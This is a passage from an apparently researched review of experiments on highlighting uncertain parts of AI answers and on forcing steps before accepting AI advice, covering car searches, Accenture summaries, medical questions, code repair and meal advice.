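Unlike a standing disclaimer, highlighting the words or figures that are probably wrong can show people what to check. Two experiments with this uncertainty highlighting had encouraging results. Microsoft researchers tested it on people comparing cars, and a team from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested it on professionals writing company summaries. In both, the researchers made the highlights more accurate than a real product's would probably be.

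### A search tool that got one car wrong

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to imagine running a delivery service in a city. Participants had to choose the SUV in each pair with more cargo space for its length, so that it would hold many packages and still be easy to park. Cargo space was measured with all the seats behind the driver folded down.

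In Experiment 1, 90 people in the United States compared five pairs of cars. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, the best OpenAI model available to outside developers in the spring of 2023. Four of the pairs were easy for the tool. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and the tool tended to give its cargo space with the seats up, which made it look smaller than the other car when it was actually roomier. This resembles the error about Moses, because the figure does belong to the 4Runner, but with the seats in a different position.

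People with the AI tool took about 1.6 minutes per pair, compared with 3.4 minutes for people with the search engine, and enjoyed the experience more (4.4 against 3.1 on a five-point scale). The two groups did about equally well on the easy pairs (95% right with the AI tool, 92% with the search engine). On the 4Runner, 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group. Yet both groups rated their results as equally reliable, so the people the tool misled apparently didn't notice.

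All 51 people in the AI group chose the car that the tool's answers favoured, so the 27 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car and the other 24 chose the right one. Whether the answer was right depended largely on how they had asked. Among those who asked only once, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions, while most who got a right answer had put it in their own words. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all received accurate answers. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to question it.

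### Red figures and second questions

For Experiment 2, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people an AI tool and asked them to compare three pairs of cars, with two easy comparisons and one hard one. A third saw plain answers, a third saw measurements in red if their token probability was 50% or less, and the rest also saw all other measurements in green. For a figure such as 47.2, only the probability of the "47" counted. OpenAI did not supply these probabilities for GPT-3.5, so the researchers used the older GPT-3.

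| | No marks | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right car in the hard pair | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Queries on the hard pair | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Queries on each easy pair | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Reliability of the results (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Search experience (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Both kinds of marking at least doubled the share of right choices on the hard pair, and both gains were statistically significant. The five-point gap between the two kinds means little with about 40 people in each group. Accuracy on the easy pairs stayed high in all three groups.

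The marks worked by getting people to ask again. The researchers looked at people who opened with a single question comparing the two cars on the ratio, since they were the most likely to be misled. Of the 19 who did this without marks, only two asked a meaningful follow-up question on either the second pair, where the tool's answer was right, or the third, where it was wrong. With marks, 5 of 24 followed up on the second pair and 15 of 31 on the third. Counting a follow-up as doubt gives a d′ of about 0.8. So the marks raised doubt more when the answer was wrong than when it was right, although about half of the people who had reason to ask again still didn't.

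An accuracy of 53% or 58% is also close to the 50% expected from guessing between two cars. People without marks did much worse than chance because the tool had steered them to the wrong car. Of those who saw the marks, some asked again and usually ended up right, while others trusted the first answer and ended up wrong. In Experiment 1, people using an ordinary search engine were right 93% of the time on the hard pair. The experiments used different models, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

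On the hard pair, both groups that saw marks took significantly longer than the group that saw none, which is desirable. On the easy pairs, only the group that saw both red and green marks was slower, so the green marks may have led to some unnecessary checking.

Satisfaction hardly changed, and none of the differences in ratings reached statistical significance. But both kinds of marking lowered both ratings, and two of the four drops came close to significance (p = 0.06). Forty people per group are too few to rule out a modest real drop. A lower reliability rating would have been fair, since the tool had just given many of them a wrong figure. People who saw no marks rated its reliability 4.1 out of 5, although three-quarters of them had just picked the wrong car.

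People who saw the marks complained more often that the tool gave no sources. Spatharioti and colleagues think the colours drew participants' attention to reliability. Someone who doubted a red figure could check it within the tool only by asking again.

### How the researchers lined up the marks with the error

Asking again was bound to help in this experiment, because the researchers had given GPT-3 hidden instructions containing the cars' correct measurements before every query except the first one on the hard pair. A model assigns a very high probability to a figure it can copy from its instructions, so those figures tended to come out green. For that first query, GPT-3 had to rely on what it had learned in training, so its figures were often wrong and tended to come out red. Anyone who then sent a second query got an answer based on the correct figures.

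A real search tool has no such correct figures to draw on. If its error comes from its training, its second answer may repeat it. In Experiment 1, the tool always gave the same answer to the same query, so someone who doubted the figure for the 4Runner's cargo space and repeated the question word for word would have seen the same wrong figure again, and might have taken this as confirmation.

The red marks would also be less accurate in real use. Token probability measures how predictable a word was for the model, not whether the claim is true. Many web pages probably give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, so a model could assign that number a high probability while misstating what it measures. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities don't always match accuracy, and that training a model on people's preferences can worsen the match. They also cite an experiment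 by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in which marking the parts of a program that people would probably edit helped programmers more than marking the parts with low token probability.

The gain in a real product would depend on how accurate the marks are, how often people act on them and whether checking gives the right answer. Suppose a highlighter marks 60% of the wrong figures and users check half of the marks, as the people in the car experiment did. They would then check 30% of the errors. If two-thirds of those checks gave the right answer, users would correct 20% of all the errors.

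The chance to get a better answer may also explain why these marks helped more than the highlighting tested by Bo and colleagues, whose participants could only accept or reject the advice. The readers who learned more errors from stories with red print could not get a second answer either.

Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, a page in its collection of design examples, uses the car-search marks to illustrate how an interface can convey uncertainty.

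### Coloured drafts at Accenture

The experiment at Accenture was closer to ordinary office work. Renée Richardson Gosline, a behavioural scientist at MIT, ran it with a group at the firm, and *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the main results. The participants wrote business research for a living. Chakraborty (2024) puts their number at 140 in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, a commentary in Fortune. Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and Accenture sponsors the magazine.

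Each person had 70 hours to write two short summaries of company profiles for executives. For each summary, they received a ChatGPT draft and the prompt that produced it, and could use as much of the draft as they liked. They could also consult any other source. The researchers described the colours in the drafts as features of a tool that Accenture might develop one day.

Orange marked statements that might be untrue, for the writer to consider removing or replacing. Blue marked information from the prompt that the draft had left out, which was listed below the draft. Purple marked text that matched the prompt, Accenture's internal databases or public sources, and so was probably right. One group saw all three colours, which the researchers called full friction. Another saw only orange and blue, which they called medium friction, and a control group saw a plain draft.

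| | Plain draft | Orange and blue | Orange, blue and purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time on the first summary | baseline | not significant | 43% |
| Extra time on the second summary | baseline | not significant | 61% |

The control group also missed more errors than the groups with marks, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. The researchers concluded that using orange and blue marks without purple ones gave the best balance between accuracy and speed.

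The purple marks don't seem to have been worth the extra time. People who saw them took much longer and detected slightly fewer omissions than people who didn't. Reassuring marks may slow people down because they have to look at every coloured passage and remember what its colour means. In the car experiment, people also worked more slowly on the easy pairs when they saw green marks, but not when they saw only red ones. Both experiments therefore suggest that marking only the doubtful parts takes less time, though neither is large enough to settle the question.

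The extra time people took with orange and blue marks wasn't statistically significant, but the article doesn't report its size. People could fit the task into any part of 70 hours, so their working times probably varied a great deal, and a group of 45 or 50 could have taken noticeably longer without the difference reaching significance. The researchers judged the added time acceptable because such a summary normally takes one to two hours without AI.

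### Reading the error figures

The control group missed 31% more errors than the people with marks, but the published account doesn't give the number of errors or the share that each group caught, so it's unclear how much the marks improved detection. If the people with marks missed 4 errors out of 10, the control group missed about 5, and the marks raised detection from 48% to 60%. If the people with marks missed only 1 in 10, detection rose from 87% to 90%.

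It also has no false alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated. The marks came from a mixture of software and human judgement. People who know where the errors are can place orange marks almost perfectly, which gives writers no reason to delete correct statements. A working tool would mark some correct statements orange, and writers who followed its advice would cut or weaken them.

The improvement on omissions is easier to interpret, and it is the most impressive result. Without help, a writer has to compare a draft with the prompt to find what is missing, and few people did. The blue list made that comparison unnecessary. Still, people who had the list dealt with only about half of the omissions. Some may have left items out on purpose, since they were free to decide what an executive needed to know.

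The marks helped less with errors in the second summary than in the first. One summary may have been harder than the other, or people may already have been getting used to the marks. The second explanation would fit Gosline's later remark, in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, that "Humans acclimate quickly." But people who had stopped looking at the marks should also have sped up, and the full set of colours added relatively more time on the second summary than on the first.

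The finished summaries were 60% to 80% identical to the ChatGPT draft by a computer measure of similarity. The researchers took this as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. That is plausible, but they had no summaries of the same company written from scratch for comparison, and those would also share many names, figures and stock phrases with the draft. Keeping most of a sound draft is also sensible. The overlap matters mainly because any error the writer misses is likely to appear in the final text almost word for word.

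The highlighting did not significantly change people's trust in AI tools or their willingness to use them. It also didn't change their answers when a survey asked whether they were now more aware of which errors to look for. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, as does Gosline in Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*. A simpler explanation is that people may have corrected the orange passages without learning anything general about AI errors. If so, their survey answers would be accurate, and the benefit would disappear in drafts without highlighting.

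### The errors left unmarked on purpose

The researchers also planted some errors that were not highlighted, which could have shown whether highlighting makes people less careful with the rest of the text. A writer who has dealt with every orange passage may assume the draft is clean and miss an unmarked error that a reader of a plain draft would have caught. A real highlighting tool always misses some errors, so its overall value depends partly on this effect.

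However, the article in MIT Sloan Management Review gives no separate result for the unmarked errors, and Stackpole and Chakraborty don't mention them. It is also unclear whether the totals of missed errors include them. If so, the marked groups' advantage is more convincing, because it already allows for any worse performance on unmarked errors. Otherwise, the figures cover only the errors that the marks were bound to help people find.

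No full research paper that would answer these questions seems to have appeared. In November 2026, MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?*, a short definition page that describes the experiment, still referred readers only to Stackpole's article on the school's own news site. In the interview with UNSW BusinessThink, Gosline mentions a forthcoming book and a study in which people who met small delays or prompts to review AI output caught more errors "without meaningfully increasing task time". The interview gives no figures, and this may be a looser description of the Accenture experiment. Gosline also mentions systems in which one AI checks another's work and suggests a second look.

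Accenture seems to have adopted the general idea of friction more than the highlighting. According to Stackpole, people who start an AI project at the firm must answer four questions about its risk, and risky projects get extra oversight. This friction comes before the work begins, so it can't help a writer find a false statement in a draft.

### What colours do to trust

Other researchers have mainly asked whether people like and trust coloured answers. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. In the first, everyone saw the same question about Beyoncé's films and co-stars, the same source text from Wikipedia and the same AI-style answer, which was about half wrong. They rated the plain answer, then saw it in six designs that showed how well each part agreed with the source.

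Some designs coloured everything on a scale from red to green, some coloured only the doubtful parts and some added a number to each part. Each design had one version for single terms and another for whole phrases. In the second experiment, other employees rated the designs using either a medical question or one about human resources.

| Ratings from 1 to 7 | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first experiment | Ease of checking, second experiment |
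|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Every term coloured | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

People preferred the version with every phrase coloured, and all the versions in the table raised trust significantly. Ease of checking improved less consistently. In the second experiment, colouring every term made the answer seem harder to check than using no colour, perhaps because there were more terms to colour. Do and colleagues also note that a red-to-green scale is a poor choice for colour-blind readers.

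Users therefore preferred the kind of full colouring that took the most time at Accenture. Neither study shows that this preference would last. The IBM employees looked at each design briefly and didn't have to produce anything with it.

Trust rose even though the answer was half wrong, which Do and colleagues regard as a sign that the colours helped people trust the system to the right degree. Those who had thought the plain answer inaccurate trusted the system more once the colours confirmed their judgement, and those who had thought it accurate trusted it less. The second group was small, with 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second. Some of this pattern would appear without colours, because when researchers group people by an unusually high or low first rating, later ratings tend to drift back towards the average. People also always saw the plain answer first, so growing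 used to the task may have affected their later ratings.

The researchers made the colours in these experiments as reliable as they could. They wrote the scores for the first experiment by hand. For the second, they compared the flawed answer with a correct version, which a real highlighter wouldn't have. They didn't measure whether anyone found more errors.

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested colours generated by a working system. Their 26 participants were journalists, film-makers, game writers and other professionals who tell stories about climate change. Each spent 20 minutes editing a script with a plain AI assistant and 20 minutes with a version that underlined quotations in colour. Both versions drew on 162 research documents and gave numbered citations.

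The software chose the underlines by searching the cited document for each quotation, not by token probability. The underline was green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one, and clicking on a quotation took the user to the right place in the document. This is a narrower test than judging whether a claim is true, but a computer can do it well. Of 1,340 quotations, 84 were underlined in yellow or red, and when the researchers checked these by hand, 79 were wrong. The assistant had made up 37 of them, credited 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6.

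A green underline meant only that the words were in the document. One participant found the assistant's material on hydrogen misleading and factually wrong, and another noticed outdated sources. The underline does nothing to prevent such errors and could make them more convincing. The researchers checked only the yellow and red quotations, so the number of bad quotations underlined in green is unknown.

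Trust was higher with the coloured version than with the plain one (5.1 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.036), and people also found the task easier. They moved the pointer over citations and quotations 21 times on average, compared with 3.5 times in the plain version. Most of this increase is hard to interpret, because 525 of the 555 movements in the coloured version were over underlined quotations, and the plain version had no underlines. The other 30 were over numbered citations, about one per person, which is fewer than in the plain version. People opened 2.6 documents on average, up from 1.8, but this difference could easily be chance.

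There is better evidence that the colours directed attention. Among the 18 people who pointed at both kinds of quotation, each yellow or red one drew 3.2 looks on average and each green one 0.9. But Xu and colleagues did not record whether people then removed the bad quotations, and they say they can't claim that the colours helped people find errors. People also felt somewhat more overloaded with information when using the coloured version (p = 0.066).

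The largest study of such indicators suggests that they affect trust only weakly and briefly. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a sign of the chatbot's confidence, such as a percentage or a label, some saw information about sources and some saw neither. The indicators had a small effect on what people thought of the answer and the chatbot, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers regardless of the indicator.

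The same researchers interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought that a very confident chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Someone who reads a green mark this way will look less carefully at passages that may contain unmarked or wrongly marked errors.

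### Marks in actual products

Google's Gemini has been the clearest example of such marks in a widely used chatbot. In May 2024, Google described a "Double-check response" button that used its search engine to look for content similar to the chatbot's statements. Statements were marked green if the search found similar content, and orange if it found different content or nothing relevant. Statements that Google couldn't evaluate, or that weren't meant as facts, had no colour.

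The orange mark could therefore mean either that a reliable website contradicted the statement, which was then probably wrong, or that no match was found, which can happen when a statement is true but obscure. People could click on an orange statement to find out which it was, if Google provided a link. Microsoft says the feature also showed the steps of the check on screen while people waited.

In November 2025, Google's *Supercharge your creativity. Stay in control* still promoted double-checking as built-in fact checking. By October 2026, Google's help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, described only a button that opens a list of sources and related links. It didn't mention colours or say that the feature had ended. Links to sources are also the usual design in ChatGPT and Claude, as Warren and colleagues note. Links let people check claims but don't show them which claims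 need checking.

Gemini's colours appeared only when someone pressed the button. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State University in which a chatbot gave 477 people false health information. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer, and some could choose whether to click it. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and the icon alone didn't reduce it. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, and since every answer was false, the experiment can't show what the button does to trust in a correct one.

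Companies also have a commercial reason to be wary of marking answers as reliable. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed could accept a chatbot that was unsure and turned out to be right, but they reacted much more strongly to the idea of one that was confident and wrong. One 17-year-old said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

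## Highlights that did not help: marking uncertain words in medical answers

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested marks that a chatbot could produce without outside help, unlike those in the car experiment and at Accenture. Participants answered medical questions no more accurately with the marks than without them. Some marks made people agree with the AI more or check it less.

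### Eight medical questions and three displays

The 192 participants were Americans who had used chatbots before and did not work in medicine. Most had a university degree, so they could probably check an answer better than the average user. As in the "I'm not sure, but" experiment, each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of AI answers, four of which were wrong. They could open the links below each answer or use a search panel on the same page.

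The answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One of them began "Spironolactone is an FDA-approved drug for treating acne". Doctors do prescribe the drug for acne, but the FDA, the US medicines regulator, has not approved it for that use. As with Moses, the false detail fits the context. The list of sources included a hint, a title that described the use as "off-label", meaning not approved by the regulator.

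All participants read the same text, and a quarter of them saw nothing else. Another quarter also saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer, which the researchers got by asking the model how uncertain it was. A third group saw a diagram of the reasoning, in which the model had also estimated a percentage for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. The rest saw each word on a red background, which was darker for words the model had given a lower probability. They could point at a word to see its score and move a slider to keep only the more uncertain words red.

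### More agreement, less checking and no better answers

The table gives the researchers' estimates, plus d′ (sensitivity) and c (the criterion), which were calculated for this report by counting each rejection of a wrong AI answer as a hit.

| | Plain text | Whole answer scored | Each step scored | Each word scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Agreed when it was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
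| Agreed when it was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final answers that were right | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| d′ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| c | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The red words made people about six points more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The marks mostly shifted the criterion, in the opposite direction from a warning. This result is only just statistically significant, and the researchers compared three displays with plain text on about ten measures, so it could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues had found the reverse on their logic questions, where people followed advice less often when its improbable words were in colour.

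If the effect is real, the unmarked words may explain it. Most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so most of the text is left unmarked, and readers may take that as a sign that it is correct. The IBM employees who trusted a half-wrong answer more once it had colours may have reacted similarly.

Agreeing with the assistant more often did not change overall accuracy here because half of its answers were wrong. If the assistant were wrong once in 20 answers, the same rates would give 86% correct final answers with red words and 81% with plain text. But this gain would come only from people trusting a reliable assistant more, and they would still miss more of its errors.

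The diagram of the reasoning had a larger effect, which was to reduce checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for plain text, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They checked less even though they were also less confident in their own answers. The researchers suggest that these people used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

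The diagram group checked less but was no less accurate, which suggests that checking hadn't helped the others much. Some links were broken, and one participant who reported verifying everything carefully got only half the questions right. The diagram group searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%), but this didn't improve their answers either.

The result for the single percentage is the most discouraging, because that score was informative. The model's four wrong answers were scored 42%, 55%, 75% and 87% uncertain, and three of its right answers 7%, 21% and 52%. Someone who rejected every answer above 50% would have been right on five of these seven. People who saw the score were right 62% of the time, slightly less often than those who saw plain text, though the difference was not significant.

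Readers may not have known what to do with the number. One participant wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) had reported the same problem in *HILL*, after showing people mock-ups of a chatbot with a confidence score. Some assumed the score reflected the number and quality of the sources.

The experiment can't show which level of detail is best, because the three displays also differed in where the scores came from and how they looked, and the diagram added arguments that the other groups didn't see. The participants were also sceptical from the start. Even those with plain text clicked links on more than half the questions, so the marks had less room to help.

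### How a word gets its score

Some of a language model's tokens are only pieces of words, so one word can have several token probabilities. To score a word, Villavicencio and colleagues took the logarithm of each piece's probability, averaged the logarithms and converted the average back:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average of ln p)

Suppose the model writes "thrombosis" as "thromb" and "osis", with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.99. The natural logarithms are −0.916 and −0.010, and their average is −0.463. Since exp(−0.463) is 0.63, the word's uncertainty is 1 − 0.63, or 37%.

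A word that the model writes in one piece, also with a probability of 0.40, gets 60%. The model was equally uncertain about both words, but "osis" is almost certain to follow "thromb", so including it in the average lowers the longer word's score. With the slider at 50%, only the shorter word would be red. Long medical terms, which readers may most need to check, therefore tend to look more certain than they should.

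The larger problem is that a low probability often means only that the model had several good ways to continue. The answer about acne later includes the phrase "effectively reduces androgen levels". The model might have given "reduces" a probability of 0.40, "lowers" 0.35 and "decreases" 0.20 (these numbers are invented). Any of these words would make the statement true, but "reduces" would count as 60% uncertain.

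After "FDA-", on the other hand, the next word is almost always "approved", so it might get a probability of 0.99 and stay white although the claim is false. The model could have avoided the error by writing "is not" instead of "is", so any doubt about the fact would appear on "is". Few readers would guess that a red "is" means the whole sentence may be wrong.

### Marking the code that needs changing

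*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether better marks would help. The researchers gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python tasks, with up to ten minutes for each. Every task came with a flawed program written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. Each participant did one task with no marks, one with low-probability code marked and one with marks on the code that other programmers had needed to change.

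To make the last kind of mark, the researchers asked nine other people to repair the same programs, six per program, and marked whatever at least four of the six had edited. They set the threshold for the probability marks so that both methods coloured almost the same amount of code, 205 characters against 203.

One program was meant to write a number in base 7 but added an extra "0" to every result. The edit-based marks covered only that "0", while the probability-based marks covered correct words such as "if", "else" and "return", where a program can continue in several ways.

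| | No marks | Low-probability code marked | Code others had edited marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests that the final program passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the marks (1 to 7) | none shown | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The marks based on edits saved time compared with the probability marks and reduced typing compared with no marks. Their gain in speed over plain code was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The evidence that people acted on the edit-based marks is fairly good, since they left 35% of the marked pieces unchanged, compared with 54% of the same pieces when nothing was marked. The probability marks made almost no difference (74% against 77%).

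This was a best case, because the marks came from people repairing the same programs. A real tool would have to learn from users' edits to other code. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that it could only learn from mistakes that people notice and correct. An error that fools nearly everyone, as Moses does, would not show up in the edits, so the tool would not mark it.

### Errors that a model repeats

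Marks based on a model's own uncertainty also miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called such mistakes self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They had a model answer each question once in its usual way and 15 more times with some randomness. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning.

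They then measured how well several methods picked out the wrong answers. The figures below are for one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on science questions. Each is the chance that a method gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
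| Probabilities of the words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking again and comparing the answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| A detector trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activity | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Asking a model the same question again and checking whether its answers agree is worse than guessing at detecting errors that repeat, because the method counts agreement as a sign of truth. Across nine models of different sizes, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many or slightly more errors that repeated. If this holds for today's models, highlights based on a model's uncertainty will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

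The last row suggests that checking the text with a different company's model could help. On questions where one of the models repeated an error, a larger model from another company made the same error only 9.6% of the time. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a similar pattern with much newer systems, which looked for 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when several systems check the same text.

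### Marking claims instead of words

*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) scores short phrases that each make one checkable claim. In its example, "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", only the year is wrong (it was 1903). Word scores may mark "physicist", which is true but hard to predict, and a single score for the sentence mixes the true and false parts. Phrase scores can mark "1901" alone.

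To train their detector, the researchers had a model answer each question 20 more times and counted how often the new answers contradicted each claim in the original. They then trained a small program to predict that count from the model's internal activity, so a finished tool needs only one answer. On the main test model, the program scored 0.94, on the same scale as in the last table, at distinguishing claims the model usually contradicted from those it usually repeated. A method based on how widely the model's probabilities were spread over possible next words scored 0.60.

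These scores measure how well a method predicts whether the model will disagree with itself, not whether it is wrong. So five people also checked 2,000 phrases against outside sources and found 18.6% of them false. The table, calculated from the published error rates, shows what would happen if a tool marked the 400 most uncertain phrases.

| | False phrases marked | False phrases left unmarked | True phrases marked | d′ |
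|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase detector | 204 | 168 | 196 | 1.30 |
| Spread of word probabilities | 129 | 243 | 271 | 0.58 |
| Marks placed at random | 74 | 298 | 326 | 0 |

The phrase detector is clearly better, but it misses 45% of the errors, and about half of its marks are false alarms. If only 2% of the phrases were false and it still marked the same share of true phrases and the same share of false ones, about one mark in 12 would be on an error. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, also lists excessive flagging as a weakness of uncertainty-based detectors, especially where errors are rare.

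The model repeats some of the unmarked errors in its other answers. Of the phrases that those answers mostly supported, 8.6% were false. These account for about 147 of the roughly 370 false phrases, so even a detector that perfectly predicted disagreement among the model's answers would give low scores to about four errors in ten. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text, and advise designers to avoid giving that impression.

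### How readers decide what to check

Even good highlights don't show readers what is doubtful about a passage or how to check it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 regular chatbot users read long AI-written texts about people, historical events and scientific ideas. The readers highlighted whatever seemed doubtful and explained why.

Readers often doubted single words or whole sentences, but sometimes they doubted an entire passage on an unfamiliar subject, or whether two statements fitted together. One reader asked how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. Highlighting either date alone would not have explained the problem. Exact dates, names and numbers made readers suspicious, as did vague explanations and passages crowded with detail. The study doesn't show whether the passages they doubted were wrong.

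Readers also considered how much effort checking would take. They were willing to look up a date, but when a whole passage seemed doubtful, they preferred to have it rewritten or gave up on it. They wanted a short list of the points most worth checking, with more detail on request.

Mei and colleagues built this into a tool called U-Lens. It lists the doubtful points in order of priority, with a possible problem and a suggested check for each. In the main test, 18 people each checked two AI-written texts before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They checked one text with U-Lens and the other with a label on every sentence showing low, medium or high support. U-Lens and the labels were based on the same scores, and people could make only five checks per text.

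| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text, in minutes | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on correct statements, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct verdicts after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |

All the differences except the one in verdicts were statistically significant. Because the scores came from the same source, much of the benefit probably came from ranking and explaining the points. But the texts came from a small model, and the researchers left out any that were nearly free of errors, so almost every point on the list was worth checking. Readers would waste more checks with a better model.

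### Text without marks

One U-Lens user also admitted to not reading the unmarked text "very carefully", and another said that if an unmarked sentence contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Several of the programmers had similarly assumed that unmarked code was correct. These remarks are worth taking seriously because Hsu and Kaiser's readers seemed to overlook a false detail when the sentence also contained a typo.

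People's behavior is less alarming, as far as anyone has measured it, because the marks don't seem to have made them neglect the unmarked code. When the programmers saw the marks based on edits, they left 87% of the unmarked pieces unchanged, compared with 79% of all pieces when there were no marks. Vasconcelos and colleagues report this difference as significant, but the 79% includes the faulty pieces that the marks would have covered, many of which people changed anyway. Leaving those pieces out gives about 87% for the plain code too, by a rough calculation from the published averages.

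The base 7 program also gives a small direct test of an unmarked error, because it lacked a step for one special case and no mark covered the gap. Three of the nine people with edit-based marks missed this error after fixing the extra "0", compared with two of the 11 with no marks. These numbers are too small to show whether the marks made a difference. Marks can't cover missing text, and in Litvak's test, the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions.

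To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to plant several errors, mark only some, and compare how often readers catch the unmarked ones with and without marks nearby. The published results from Accenture don't include this comparison.

Suppose readers of plain text catch 40% of the errors, and a tool marks 55% of them, as the phrase detector did. Readers who check every mark would catch more errors than readers of plain text, even if they ignored the unmarked text. If they check only half the marks, as people did in the car experiment, they catch 27% of the errors. They would then have to catch at least 28% of the unmarked errors to match readers of plain text. With the weaker marks based on word probabilities, they would have to catch 35% of the unmarked errors, so even a small drop in attention to the unmarked text would cancel the benefit.

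## Forced steps: deciding first, waiting, or checking before accepting AI advice

People can ignore highlights, and in the car experiment about half of those who had reason to follow up a red figure didn't. So researchers have tried interfaces that make people do something before they can see or accept an AI's advice. They call this cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

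### Holding back advice about meals

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test of forced steps with AI advice. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had less but tasted similar. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten.

A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and was right three times out of four. The rest of the time it overlooked the worst ingredient and suggested replacing the next worst, which was already low in carbohydrates. The advice came with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see what was missing.

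Some people saw the advice at once, with an explanation that gave the estimated cut in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. In one version, a percentage also appeared when the AI was unsure. Three other designs held the same advice back:

- People had to click a button to see it.
- People had to choose alone first, and could then see the advice and change their minds.
- People had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

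The results cover 199 Americans, who each tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions per design. A comparison group had no AI. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The last row isn't in the paper but follows from the first and fourth, because the advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| | No AI | Advice with an explanation | Advice after a forced step |
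|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | no advice | 64% | 48% |
| Made some other mistake when the advice was wrong | 51% | 27% | 26% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the advice was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the forced steps made people less likely to follow it and more than tripled their correct choices. But people without AI still did much better on the same questions, so the steps undid less than half of the harm from the wrong advice. When the researchers also required the best replacement, 9% were right after a forced step, compared with 3% with plain explanations and 18% with no AI.

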